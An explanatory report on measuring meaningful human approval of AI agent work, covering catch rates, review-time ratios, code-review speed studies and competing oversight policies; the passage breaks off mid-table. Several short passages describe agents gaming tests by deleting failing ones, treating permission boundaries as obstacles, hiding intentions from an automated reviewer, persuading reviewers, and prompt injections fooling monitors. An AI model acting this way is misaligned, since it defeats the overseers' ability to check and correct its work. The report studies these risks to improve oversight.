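# How much review time makes a human approval of AI agent work meaningful

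## What an approval is and how review time is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company database, without a person directing each step. A run can last seconds or days. An approval is a person's decision to let an agent's action, plan or finished work go ahead. Usually a person has to give one at some point, such as before a command runs, new code joins a product or money leaves an account. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs of some human involvement in 73% of a sample of nearly a million tool uses.

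Human approval is meant to stop an AI agent's work when it is wrong. But a reviewer who has ten seconds for a command, or twenty minutes for a week's worth of code, may approve nearly everything, and the log will look much the same as it would after a careful check. Determining how much review time is enough therefore requires measuring how often reviewers reject wrong work and how much time they spend relative to the amount of work they review.

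### From instruction to approval

Suppose a developer tells an agent to add a refund option to a shop's checkout page. A language model receives the instruction and a list of tools it can use. It produces a request, perhaps to open a file. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. This loop may repeat thousands of times as the agent reads code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. The agent may also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the job.

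An agent stops when it finishes, has a question, or reaches a step that needs permission. Anthropic classified the causes of half a million stops by its coding agent, Claude Code. In 35% of them the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

A person may approve a single action, such as running a command. The harness asks for approval with a permission prompt and waits for the answer. Claude Code's default settings, as of early 2026, require this for every action. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe a loan agent that pulls a credit history, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems. They want the reviewer to see the specific resource that the action will affect, which seems right, because "delete old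 records" is hard to judge without knowing which records. A prompt takes seconds to answer, though the stakes can be large. Judging by the action alone, Hsu and colleagues rank a tool that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval as riskier than an agent that works entirely by itself but can only read data. If one agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction from it and a third submits it, a reviewer who approves each step separately may find every step unobjectionable without ever judging the transaction as a whole.

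A person may also approve a plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that many of them put real effort into drafting plans with their agents, because changing a design takes less work than changing code. A plan is short enough to read in full, but it only states what the agent is supposed to do. One developer had watched an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, make a different one elsewhere. Approving a plan gives some assurance about the result only if someone or something also checks that the agent followed it.

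A person can also approve an agent's finished work. In software this is usually a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before merging it into the main code. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked about this kind of review more than any other, and they rarely watched their agents at work. How closely they read varied a lot. One approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer knowing how the code worked. Another, who had not written the code, admitted to a "very surface level" understanding of it. Several also found that after an agent fixed one problem, they had to review the whole change again because the agent may have altered other parts.

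### What makes an approval meaningful

In this report, an approval is meaningful if the reviewer had the information and authority to refuse, and would probably have refused had the work been wrong. Because this depends on what the reviewer would have done with faulty work, nobody can check it by looking at a single approval of sound work, but one can estimate it over many items with two numbers.

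The catch rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer refuses or flags, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer refuses or flags. Both are needed because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also refuses all the sound work. If a reviewer refuses 3% of items at random, both rates are 3% on average, and the approved items are as likely to be faulty as the submitted ones. Review improves the approved work only to the extent that the catch rate exceeds the false rejection rate.

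A reviewer's catch rate depends on the type of fault and the conditions of the review, so any reported rate needs a description of both. The same reviewer may notice nearly every change that fails a test but miss most silent defects, the errors that leave the work looking complete and pass the visible tests. The rate can also drop because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it) or approval fatigue (the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests).

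To have enough information, the reviewer needs access to the files and also has to know what the agent was supposed to do, what it changed, and enough about the surrounding system to recognise a bad change. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one person who used an agent that another team had set up and thought that team had probably chosen the model as well. Another interviewee was unsure what reasoning the agents were using. These were heavy users with years of programming experience, so a less experienced reviewer probably knows less.

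Authority is a separate condition because a reviewer can have a high catch rate without it. If a reviewer flags nine out of ten faulty releases and a manager ships them anyway, the catch rate is 90% but the faults still reach customers. A reviewer's refusal has to stop the work, or at least send it to someone who can stop it.

Hsu and colleagues also judge approval by what people do rather than what the settings require. They place an agent in the tier where a person approves every material action only if the logs show reviewers taking time, sometimes editing and sometimes rejecting. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, they classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help when uncertain, even if the software still requires a click at every step.

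### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval is the amount by which it lowers the chance that the work is faulty. If 100 of 1,000 items are faulty and a reviewer refuses 3% of sound work, the reviewer refuses 27 of the 900 sound items and approves 873. With a catch rate of 15%, the reviewer stops 15 of the faulty items and approves the other 85. The share of faulty work is then 8.9% among the 958 approved items, down from 10% before review.

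This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With *p* for the share of items that are faulty, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false rejection rate:

P(faulty, given approval) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

For the first row below, that is 0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 0.085 / 0.958.

| Catch rate | Faulty items approved | Sound items approved | Approval rate | Fault rate among approved items |
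|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85 | 873 | 95.8% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 50 | 873 | 92.3% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 873 | 88.3% | 1.1% |

If the reviewer catches 15% of faults, an approval means very little, because the review lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8.9%. The refusals are not very useful either, since 27 of the 42 are of sound work. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults makes the same number of mistaken refusals.

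The approval rate moves much less, from 95.8% to 88.3%, and it depends on the quality of the incoming work as well as on the reviewer. If the reviewer who catches 90% of faults has a better agent, one that gets only 1% of items wrong, the approval rate is 96.1%, almost the same as the 95.8% for the reviewer who catches only 15%. An outsider who knows only that a team approves 96% of its agent's work cannot tell which of the two reviewers it has. The volume of approved work is no better as evidence. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the payments company Stripe that it merges more than 1,300 agent-produced pull requests a week after human review, but that number is compatible with any catch rate.

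An average catch rate can also hide which faults get through. Suppose half of the 100 faulty items contain visible errors and half contain silent defects, and the reviewer catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The overall catch rate is then 50%, as in the middle row of the table, but 45 of the 50 faulty items the reviewer misses contain silent defects.

The 10% starting rate is an assumption, and it may be too low for long tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight human hours without human help in October 2026, up from 13% in March. Some of the other 65% needed only minor help, and in others the agent may have reported its failure openly, so they are not all faulty items awaiting approval. If half of the incoming work were faulty,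 46.7% of approved items would be faulty at a 15% catch rate, and 9.3% at a 90% catch rate.

### The review ratio and its three denominators

The review ratio is human review time divided by a stated measure of the work under review. That measure can be the agent's running time, the time a person would have needed for the same work, or the amount of output.

Suppose an agent runs for four hours and delivers 4,000 changed lines of code, which a person would have needed five eight-hour days to write. A reviewer approves the work after 20 minutes. The ratio of review time to work time is 1:12 against the agent's 240 minutes and 1:120 against the person's 2,400 minutes. Measured against the output, the reading speed, or inspection rate, is 12,000 lines an hour, which is more than three lines a second. The same review sounds defensible when described as one minute for every twelve minutes of work,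 but at three lines a second it sounds as if the reviewer only scrolled through the code.

Running time is the easiest denominator to get, because the harness records it, but it is also the most likely to mislead, because a faster agent raises the ratio even when the review stays the same. If next year's agent delivers the same 4,000 lines in one hour instead of four, the ratio for a 20-minute review rises from 1:12 to 1:3. If the agent needs only ten minutes, the ratio is 2:1 and the reviewer seems to spend twice as long on the work as the agent did, though the code is no shorter and the reviewer reads no more of it. Paying for a faster mode has the same effect. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode for that model, with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price per token (the unit of text by which AI companies bill). If the whole four-hour job sped up by that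 factor, it would take 96 minutes and the ratio would be 1:4.8.

Parallel work also makes the ratio of review time to agent time ambiguous. Ten subagents working side by side for four hours use four hours of clock time but forty hours of agent time, so 20 minutes of review is 1:12 by the first measure and 1:120 by the second. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses total agent time and reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday across the company's research organisation in mid-August 2026. At that average, staff who reviewed all day would reach a ratio of 1:3.1, and staff who reviewed for one hour of an eight-hour day would reach about 1:25. Anthropic similarly calls the length of a run in its own data an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because better models finish sooner and subagents do more at once.

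The time a person would need to do the work does not shrink when agents speed up, so it is a better guide to how much work the reviewer is answering for. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures difficulty this way. Its "time horizon" for a model is the human completion time of the software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Usually nobody has done the work by hand, so the human time in the ratio is a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the five-day estimate would put the ratio anywhere between about 1:52 and 1:276.

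The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to the risk that an AI agent will fail at it. Fithian compared how long 228 tasks took people with how well 26 AI systems performed on them. Among tasks that took people between two and thirty minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A reviewer who allocates attention in proportion to human time would therefore give a thirty-minute task ten times as much scrutiny as a three-minute one, even though the agent is only slightly more likely to fail at it.

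Output is the denominator closest to the reviewer's task of reading, but it is crude. If 3,000 of the 4,000 lines are test data generated by a program, a sensible reviewer skips them and reads the remaining 1,000 at 3,000 lines an hour. Some of the worst things an agent can do, such as deleting a database, may leave no lines to read. Outside software, the unit also has to change, to pages, transactions or customer records.

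The fairest count for the numerator includes all the minutes a person spends examining the plan, the work in progress and the result, including every repeat after a fix. The time between a request and its answer in a log is only an upper limit on review time, since the request may sit unread. Counting only the final read gives too low a figure when the person has also examined earlier work. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, and a person who steps in halfway has normally looked at some of the work.

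### How long agents now work unattended

By late 2026, agents can work for much longer than four hours. Anthropic reports that in its own testing, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, can work on loosely defined engineering tasks for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Nine months earlier, in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent an empty project and asked it to build a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. To review all of it in 20 minutes, a person would have to read about 90,000 lines an hour.

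Runs in everyday use were much shorter at the start of the year. Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns, measured from when it starts work to when it stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. These figures predate the current models and count every turn equally, whatever its length, so they understate how much of the total work happens in long runs.

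The human-time measure has grown faster still. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November 2026 update that the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A leading model can therefore now complete a job about the size of the five-day example. If the doubling continued for a year, the equivalent job would take a person about ten working weeks. If a reviewer still spent 20 minutes on it, the ratio of review time to human work time would be about 1:1,200.

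## Five answers to how much human review is needed

If agents' jobs keep doubling in length while the reviewer's working day stays the same, reviewers cannot keep examining the same share of the work. The people who build, study and use agents disagree about what should change, and many hold more than one of the five views below.

### Set a minimum

The oldest answer comes from code inspection, a formal method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. A small group reads the code in advance and then goes through it together at a planned pace, looking for defects. The pace is planned on the theory that, above a certain speed, people still look at the lines and approve them but no longer work out what the code does. An organisation should therefore cap the size of each change and the number of lines a person reviews per hour.

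Software teams could once manage without such caps because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls this a happy accident. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Brian Houck, writing in *What are code reviews even for* from DX, a company that studies developer productivity, thinks teams have brought much of the overload on themselves. They knew long before AI that they should keep changes small and review them often, in sessions of limited length, but they mostly didn't.

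If nobody can carefully read more than *r* lines an hour, reviewing a change of *L* lines takes at least *L*/*r* hours. The right value of *r* is an empirical question, but at an illustrative 500 lines an hour, the 4,000-line job from the earlier example needs eight hours of reading, not 20 minutes. Houck reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, which is 34 minutes of an eight-hour day, or 280 lines at this pace. Reviewing the 4,000 lines from that one four-hour agent run would therefore take the daily review time of about 14 developers.

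Someone who believes in the minimum would accept that result, reasoning that a team can responsibly approve only as much as its reviewers can read, and that an agent that writes more only lengthens the queue. The rule is also easy to enforce, because a team can check a log for approvals that came too fast. But the log can't show whether a slow approval was careful, and a rule in lines per hour doesn't cover actions that leave no lines to read.

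### Improve the evidence

Researchers in human-computer interaction tend to focus more on what the reviewer sees than on how long the review takes. Suppose an agent reports that all tests pass, and would send the same message whether it had fixed the code or deleted the failing test. A reviewer who studies that message for an hour learns no more than one who glances at it. With a list of deleted tests, the reviewer could spot the problem in seconds. If sound and faulty work look identical to the reviewer, the catch rate cannot exceed the false rejection rate (both defined earlier), however long the review lasts.

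The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is a famous case of this. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor then went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours. The operators had plenty of time to look at their instruments, but the readings were misleading.

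Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents. They agree that permission prompts work badly, but they want to redesign the prompts and keep human approval. One instruction to reorganise a login system can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file write or command. They cite browser warnings about unsafe websites as a precedent. Most people used to ignore these warnings, and some experts wanted to abolish them. Researchers instead simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, after which more people heeded them. For agents, Wang and colleagues suggest that software look for ambiguities in a task before work starts, while the user is still thinking about it, and draft a set of permissions for the user to edit.

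They argue for keeping the person mainly because only the user has some of the relevant information. Whether an agent can safely delete every temporary file in a folder depends on how the user works, and even a better model cannot infer that from an instruction that doesn't mention it. I find this more convincing than their appeal to industry practice.

They found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent was running, and none relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. OpenAI released a feature that does this the same month, and Anthropic made its own version the default on several plans in August.

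Better evidence also raises the problem of who supplies it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that review becomes a formality if the reviewer sees only the proposed action. It recommends including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. But an agent that has made a mistake may argue persuasively that its action is fine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. A human reviewer probably needs some explanation to follow a long job, but the agent could talk a human into a bad decision too.

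### Ask less often and in better places

Designers of tiered approval assume that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention and try to direct it to requests where a person's judgment could change the outcome. In AWS's proposed baseline, an agent can read data without asking, one person approves each low-risk change, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. Fixed rules ultimately determine each request's tier. A language model should not decide this alone, because hidden instructions in a document could cause it to class a dangerous request as routine. If nobody answers in time, the system normally blocks the action.

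Osmani would base the depth of code review on what happens if the change breaks, how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. A solo developer's prototype may need little beyond tests, while a ten-year-old system that handles customers' money needs much more. Houck points to a system at Meta that automatically reviews selected changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones to people.

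Developers can also do the sorting themselves. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, wants developers to check their agents' work themselves and then tell colleagues exactly where they need help. A developer might write that a default setting has flipped, explain why this should be safe, and ask whether anyone can think of a way it could fail. If the developer has nothing to ask, and the team has enough trust and automated testing, Bakker would merge the change without further review.

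The timing of review also matters, because a person can object to a plan before the agent does any mistaken work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. Users may think harder about plans, or plans may give them more to disagree with. For long jobs, a team can add checkpoints, which are planned stops where a person reviews the work so far.

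Spot checks, which are careful reviews of a sample, are another way to use limited review time. A reviewer with an hour for 30 finished items can give each one two minutes or read six of them for ten minutes each. Reading six should give a better idea of how often the agent fails, but it means the reviewer accepts the other 24 unread.

The weak point of all these schemes is the sorting. If 60% of faulty items land in the tier that people review, and the reviewers catch 90% of those, the overall catch rate is only 54%. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 60%.

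Tiers also tend to weaken over time. Wang and colleagues observe that users widen an agent's permissions each time they click "always allow", and that only two of the products they examined offered any way to narrow them again. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a software team that made review optional but agreed that riskier changes should still get human review. Within a few weeks, under pressure to deliver, the team had stopped requesting reviewers even for the riskier changes. This is one team's experience, but it suggests that the software should enforce the tiers, since busy authors may not.

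### Stop asking people for routine approvals

The teams behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents go further and argue that frequent prompts can make users less safe. By default, OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit files only in certain folders and cannot use the network. Anything beyond that used to require the user's approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users gave the agent full access to avoid the interruptions, while others approved commands they did not understand. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had told Codex to run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which lets it do almost anything.

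OpenAI's alternative keeps the sandbox but has a separate agent judge each request to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues think the separation matters because OpenAI optimises the working agent to finish the task, which pushes it to treat permission boundaries as obstacles. The reviewing agent only decides whether the action should run. When it refuses, it gives a reason, and the working agent can look for a safer approach without interrupting a person.

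Anthropic argues for automated review by pointing to the burden on users, who would otherwise face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in the middle of other work. It compares its automated reviewer with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a much lower standard than an attentive expert. That is the right comparison if most users do click through. Anthropic concedes that switching is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewing agent doesn't monitor.

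Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, makes a similar argument about code review in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), a reply to Houck. Laycock agrees that teams need to share knowledge, train junior engineers and keep a common architecture, but thinks a review of finished code is a poor time to do it. Laycock argues that engineers should debate alternatives before anyone builds one, and that junior engineers learn more from working alongside an experienced colleague than from reading that colleague's finished code. In Laycock's view, automated tests can enforce the important architectural rules, and nobody should spend attention on formatting.

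The remaining human review would be "review by exception", in which people look only at fundamental architectural changes, sensitive security boundaries, changes that could do widespread damage, and anything the team feels unsure about. Laycock argues that if an agent writes ten times as much code and a senior engineer must still review every line, the organisation only gets a bigger backlog. Beck, in *Party of one for code review*, similarly notes that the traditional case for review assumed several people working at a pace that made review feasible.

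Laycock does not want to replace the human reviewer with an AI agent and leave the rest of the process unchanged, because that would automate a ceremony without asking why it exists. Anthropic's position is somewhat different. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company observes that people only skim many pull requests, and it offers a team of agents to read them in depth. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* leaves people to judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

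The Claude Code team aims for the smallest amount of human review time that does not raise reverts (changes the team has to undo) or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026, written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt). In a passage that the blogger Willison (2026) quotes, Wang and the co-writers call the question of whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it.

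A target based on results is better than one based on hours for their own sake. But counts of reverts and incidents include only the faults that somebody noticed. A silent defect can stay in the code for months without affecting either count, and if fewer people read the code, fewer are likely to find it by chance.

Automated reviewers may also lack independence. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is the same model that wrote the code, so the author and the reviewer may share blind spots. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a malicious instruction that fools the working model may also fool the model guarding it. In an interview that Willison published, members of the team said they still review critical changes by hand and rely more on automated review for the product's outer layers.

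### Keep the person for responsibility

Some people would want a human approver even if software caught more errors. Houck cites research in which one developer could not fully delegate the final review because "my approval puts my name on it". Houck also cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. Developers also used reviews to explore alternatives, share knowledge and find out what their teammates were building. If an AI system reviews a change, the code may be fine, but nobody on the team has learned anything from the review. This may become a problem only months later, during an outage, when nobody remembers why the system works as it does.

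The software engineer ezyang (2025) notes that AI models often write overly defensive code, with checks for situations that cannot arise. A reviewer who only wanted those checks removed could paste the review comments straight into Claude Code. The reviewer sends them to the colleague who submitted the code because that colleague evidently didn't think the checks were a problem, and the two of them need to agree. Armin Ronacher, whom Willison also quotes, makes the same point about having to ask colleagues before changing their part of a system. He says much of the resulting delay was waste, but some of it was how people reached a shared understanding of the system.

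On this view, a review should last long enough for the approver to explain the decision afterwards. Bakker expects developers to know which public interfaces and behaviours changed and what the risks are, but not to know every line an agent wrote. For the 4,000-line job, that might take an hour or two instead of eight. The approval could still fail the test of a meaningful one, because a person can explain the design of a change well and still miss a silent defect in it.

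It is also unclear how much a person needs to understand to be responsible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, roughly 90% of which Claude now writes. The team's account of its process has a section titled "You land it, you own it". These positions are compatible if an engineer can understand one change well enough to be responsible for it without understanding the whole codebase. That is easier for a change to a menu than for one that affects every part of the product.

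The main objection is that a responsible person can easily become a scapegoat. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly young pilots, used to monitoring automated aircraft, suddenly had to fly this one. One of them raised the nose too far. At the most extreme angle, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American headlines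 focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

Elish accepts that people have to be accountable, since a machine cannot be. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's or the manager's.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds the same pattern in a survey of 41 policy documents. The policies ask people to oversee algorithms, which most of the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. The requirement then gives false comfort. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than people and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to catch the failure. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators' work,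 despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green adds that none of the policies that call for "meaningful" oversight define it. Under some guidance, an official who almost always agrees with the algorithm doesn't count as a real check, but Green doubts that more disagreement would help, because people often override algorithms that are right. In this report's terms, such overrides raise the false rejection rate without necessarily raising the catch rate. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, by explaining in writing why it suits the decision, showing evidence that people can oversee it, and winning public approval.

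These objections are very strong when the approver has ten seconds, an agent that another team set up and no say over the deadline. They are much weaker for Bakker's developer, who knows the project, chose to use the agent and can decline to submit its work. Holding someone responsible is fair only if they had enough time, information and authority to do better. So anyone who wants to keep a human approver so that someone is responsible still has to say how much time and what information that person needs, and therefore has to address the first two views.

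### Where the views part

Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts. A minimum review time makes sense only if more time raises the catch rate. If people who get twice as long find hardly any more faults, the extra time is wasted, and the case for better evidence becomes stronger. It also matters whether reviewers judge the fiftieth prompt as well as the first. If the catch rate falls as prompts accumulate, adding harmless requests makes the dangerous ones more likely to get through.

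Better displays can save reading time only if they reveal the faults that matter. Silent defects are the hardest to reveal, because an agent that does not detect its own mistake will leave it out of the summary. Partial review is enough if someone can predict where the serious faults are likely to be, or if the team can tolerate serious faults in the part nobody reads. The case for automated approval depends on whether software catches more faults than people do under real working conditions, and on whether it misses the same faults as the agent it reviews.

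A catch rate can show whether the reviewer had a realistic chance of noticing the fault, but whether they should be held responsible for the decision anyway is partly a moral question that the rate can't settle.

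## Code review: how fast people can read and how much agents write

Software engineers have studied since the 1970s whether reviewers miss more defects when they read faster, and they typically recommend a limit of a few hundred lines an hour. Agents have since greatly increased the amount of code to review, and records from several hundred companies show how reviewers have coped.

### The evidence for a speed limit

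In the inspection meetings Fagan introduced at IBM, one person paraphrases the code piece by piece while the others list its defects. The code's author later fixes them, and a moderator checks the fixes. The moderator also records how many lines the group covered, how long it took and how many defects it found. With enough of these records, a team can compare its slow inspections with its fast ones.

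Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, compared review speed with the share of defects found by people who review alone. They used two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers write a series of small programs and log the time and defects at each step. At 200 lines an hour or slower, code reviews found more than half of the defects and design reviews found nearly two-thirds. Review speed still made a significant difference after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for each programmer's ability and other features of the process.

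The other well-known limits come from a study at Cisco by Jason Cohen of Smart Bear Software, a company that sold a code review tool. According to Smart Bear's own summary in CM Crossroads, 50 developers on three continents used the tool for ten months to review every change to Cisco's conferencing software before it entered the shared code. By the time the study ended in May 2006, the tool had recorded 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code, along with the hours people spent and the defects they logged.

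Reviewers logged far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a review covered more than 200 lines or when they read faster. Smart Bear therefore recommends reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. It also says that anyone reading faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

The limit on how long a review session should last has the least evidence behind it. Smart Bear divided 400 lines by 400 lines an hour to get one hour, then cited the general observation that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

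Cisco's own developers must have put more than two-thirds of their code through reviews larger than the recommended maximum of 400 lines. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each. At 400 lines each, they would have covered only a million.

### How far to trust the limits

The number of defects found per line equals the number present per line multiplied by the share that the reviewer catches. Cohen's study measured only the product, so it doesn't show what share reviewers caught. If a reviewer finds five defects in 1,000 lines, there may have been five or fifty. Large changes often contain generated or relocated code with few mistakes, so defects found per line could fall as changes get larger even if reviewers stayed equally alert.

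In about 15% of the reviews Smart Bear studied, the code's author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, and these reviews found very few defects. The authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught the mistakes, because reviewers often disputed the notes or raised problems elsewhere in the code. The low defect count alone could not have shown which explanation was right, and a low count in a fast review is just as ambiguous.

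Cisco's reviewers also chose their own pace. Someone who finds a defect has to stop, describe it and perhaps discuss it, so faulty code takes longer to review. Slow reviews would therefore show more defects per line, and the graph would slope downwards, even if speed had no effect on anyone's attention. Smart Bear tells readers to expect about 15 defects an hour. If that rate held at every speed, a reviewer who covered 200 lines an hour would log 75 defects per 1,000 lines, and one who covered 1,000 lines an hour would log 15.

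Smart Bear also had a commercial interest in the results. This matters most for its claim that lightweight reviews with a tool work well, but the company also chose which findings to publish.

Kemerer and Paulk's study is stronger on most of these points. It measured the share of defects found and adjusted for ability, so the result isn't just due to good programmers reading slowly. But the programmers were reviewing their own code. An author already knows what each line is for and can probably read it faster than a stranger could, but is also likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Someone reviewing an agent's work doesn't have that knowledge and, with luck, doesn't share the misunderstanding. The programs written in training were also small, whereas a change to a large product can be wrong because of code that the reviewer never opens.

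The "more than half" figure is also a share of individual defects, while the catch rate in this report is a share of faulty items. If a change contains three defects and the reviewer has an even chance of spotting each one independently, the chance of spotting at least one is 87.5%, compared with 50% for a change with a single defect. So a careful reader is much more likely to send back a generally sloppy change than one with a single serious mistake, but may do so after noticing only one of its defects. Researchers can also count only the defects that somebody eventually found, which makes the measured share higher than the true one.

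Neither study assigned reading speeds at random, so we can't tell from them how many more defects a fast reader would find by slowing down. The next section covers experiments that vary the time people get, which are better suited to measuring this. The thresholds of 200 and 400 lines an hour are approximate, but reviewing 4,000 lines in 20 minutes means reading 12,000 lines an hour. That is 30 to 60 times faster, and no plausible correction to these studies would eliminate the difference.

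### What the limits would require

At 200 to 400 lines an hour, the 4,000-line job from the earlier example takes 10 to 20 hours to review, or seven to 20 sittings of 60 to 90 minutes. A person would have needed 40 hours to write the code, so the review takes a quarter to half that time. The agent needed four hours, so the review takes 2.5 to 5 times as long as the agent's run.

If the agent finished one such job every working day, the team would need 1.25 to 2.5 people reviewing for eight hours a day. The 30,000 lines that OpenAI's coding agent wrote in 25 hours would take 75 to 150 hours to read, or about two to four working weeks.

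A team can ask the agent to deliver the 4,000 lines as ten or twenty smaller changes. This meets Smart Bear's size limit and probably makes each change easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce the total reading time. The team can reduce that only by leaving some of the code unread. Skipping 3,000 lines of generated test data, as in the earlier example, would cut the reading to 2.5 to 5 hours. This is safe only if somebody knows in advance which 3,000 lines are harmless.

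### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

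The company approached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

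Counting pull requests understates how much more reviewers had to read, because the median request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Twice as many requests at 1.7 times the median length comes to roughly 3.5 times as many lines per reviewer, though medians give only a rough idea of the total. Most individual requests were still well within Smart Bear's size limit. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, 61 lines take 9 to 18 minutes to review.

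The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues divide these reviews into those with a written comment and "silent" approvals without one. The table below combines the share of each with the growth in volume, counting 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 before the target. The figures are approximate.

| Human review | Share before | Number before | Share after | Number after |
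|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 39% | 39 | 21% | 65 |
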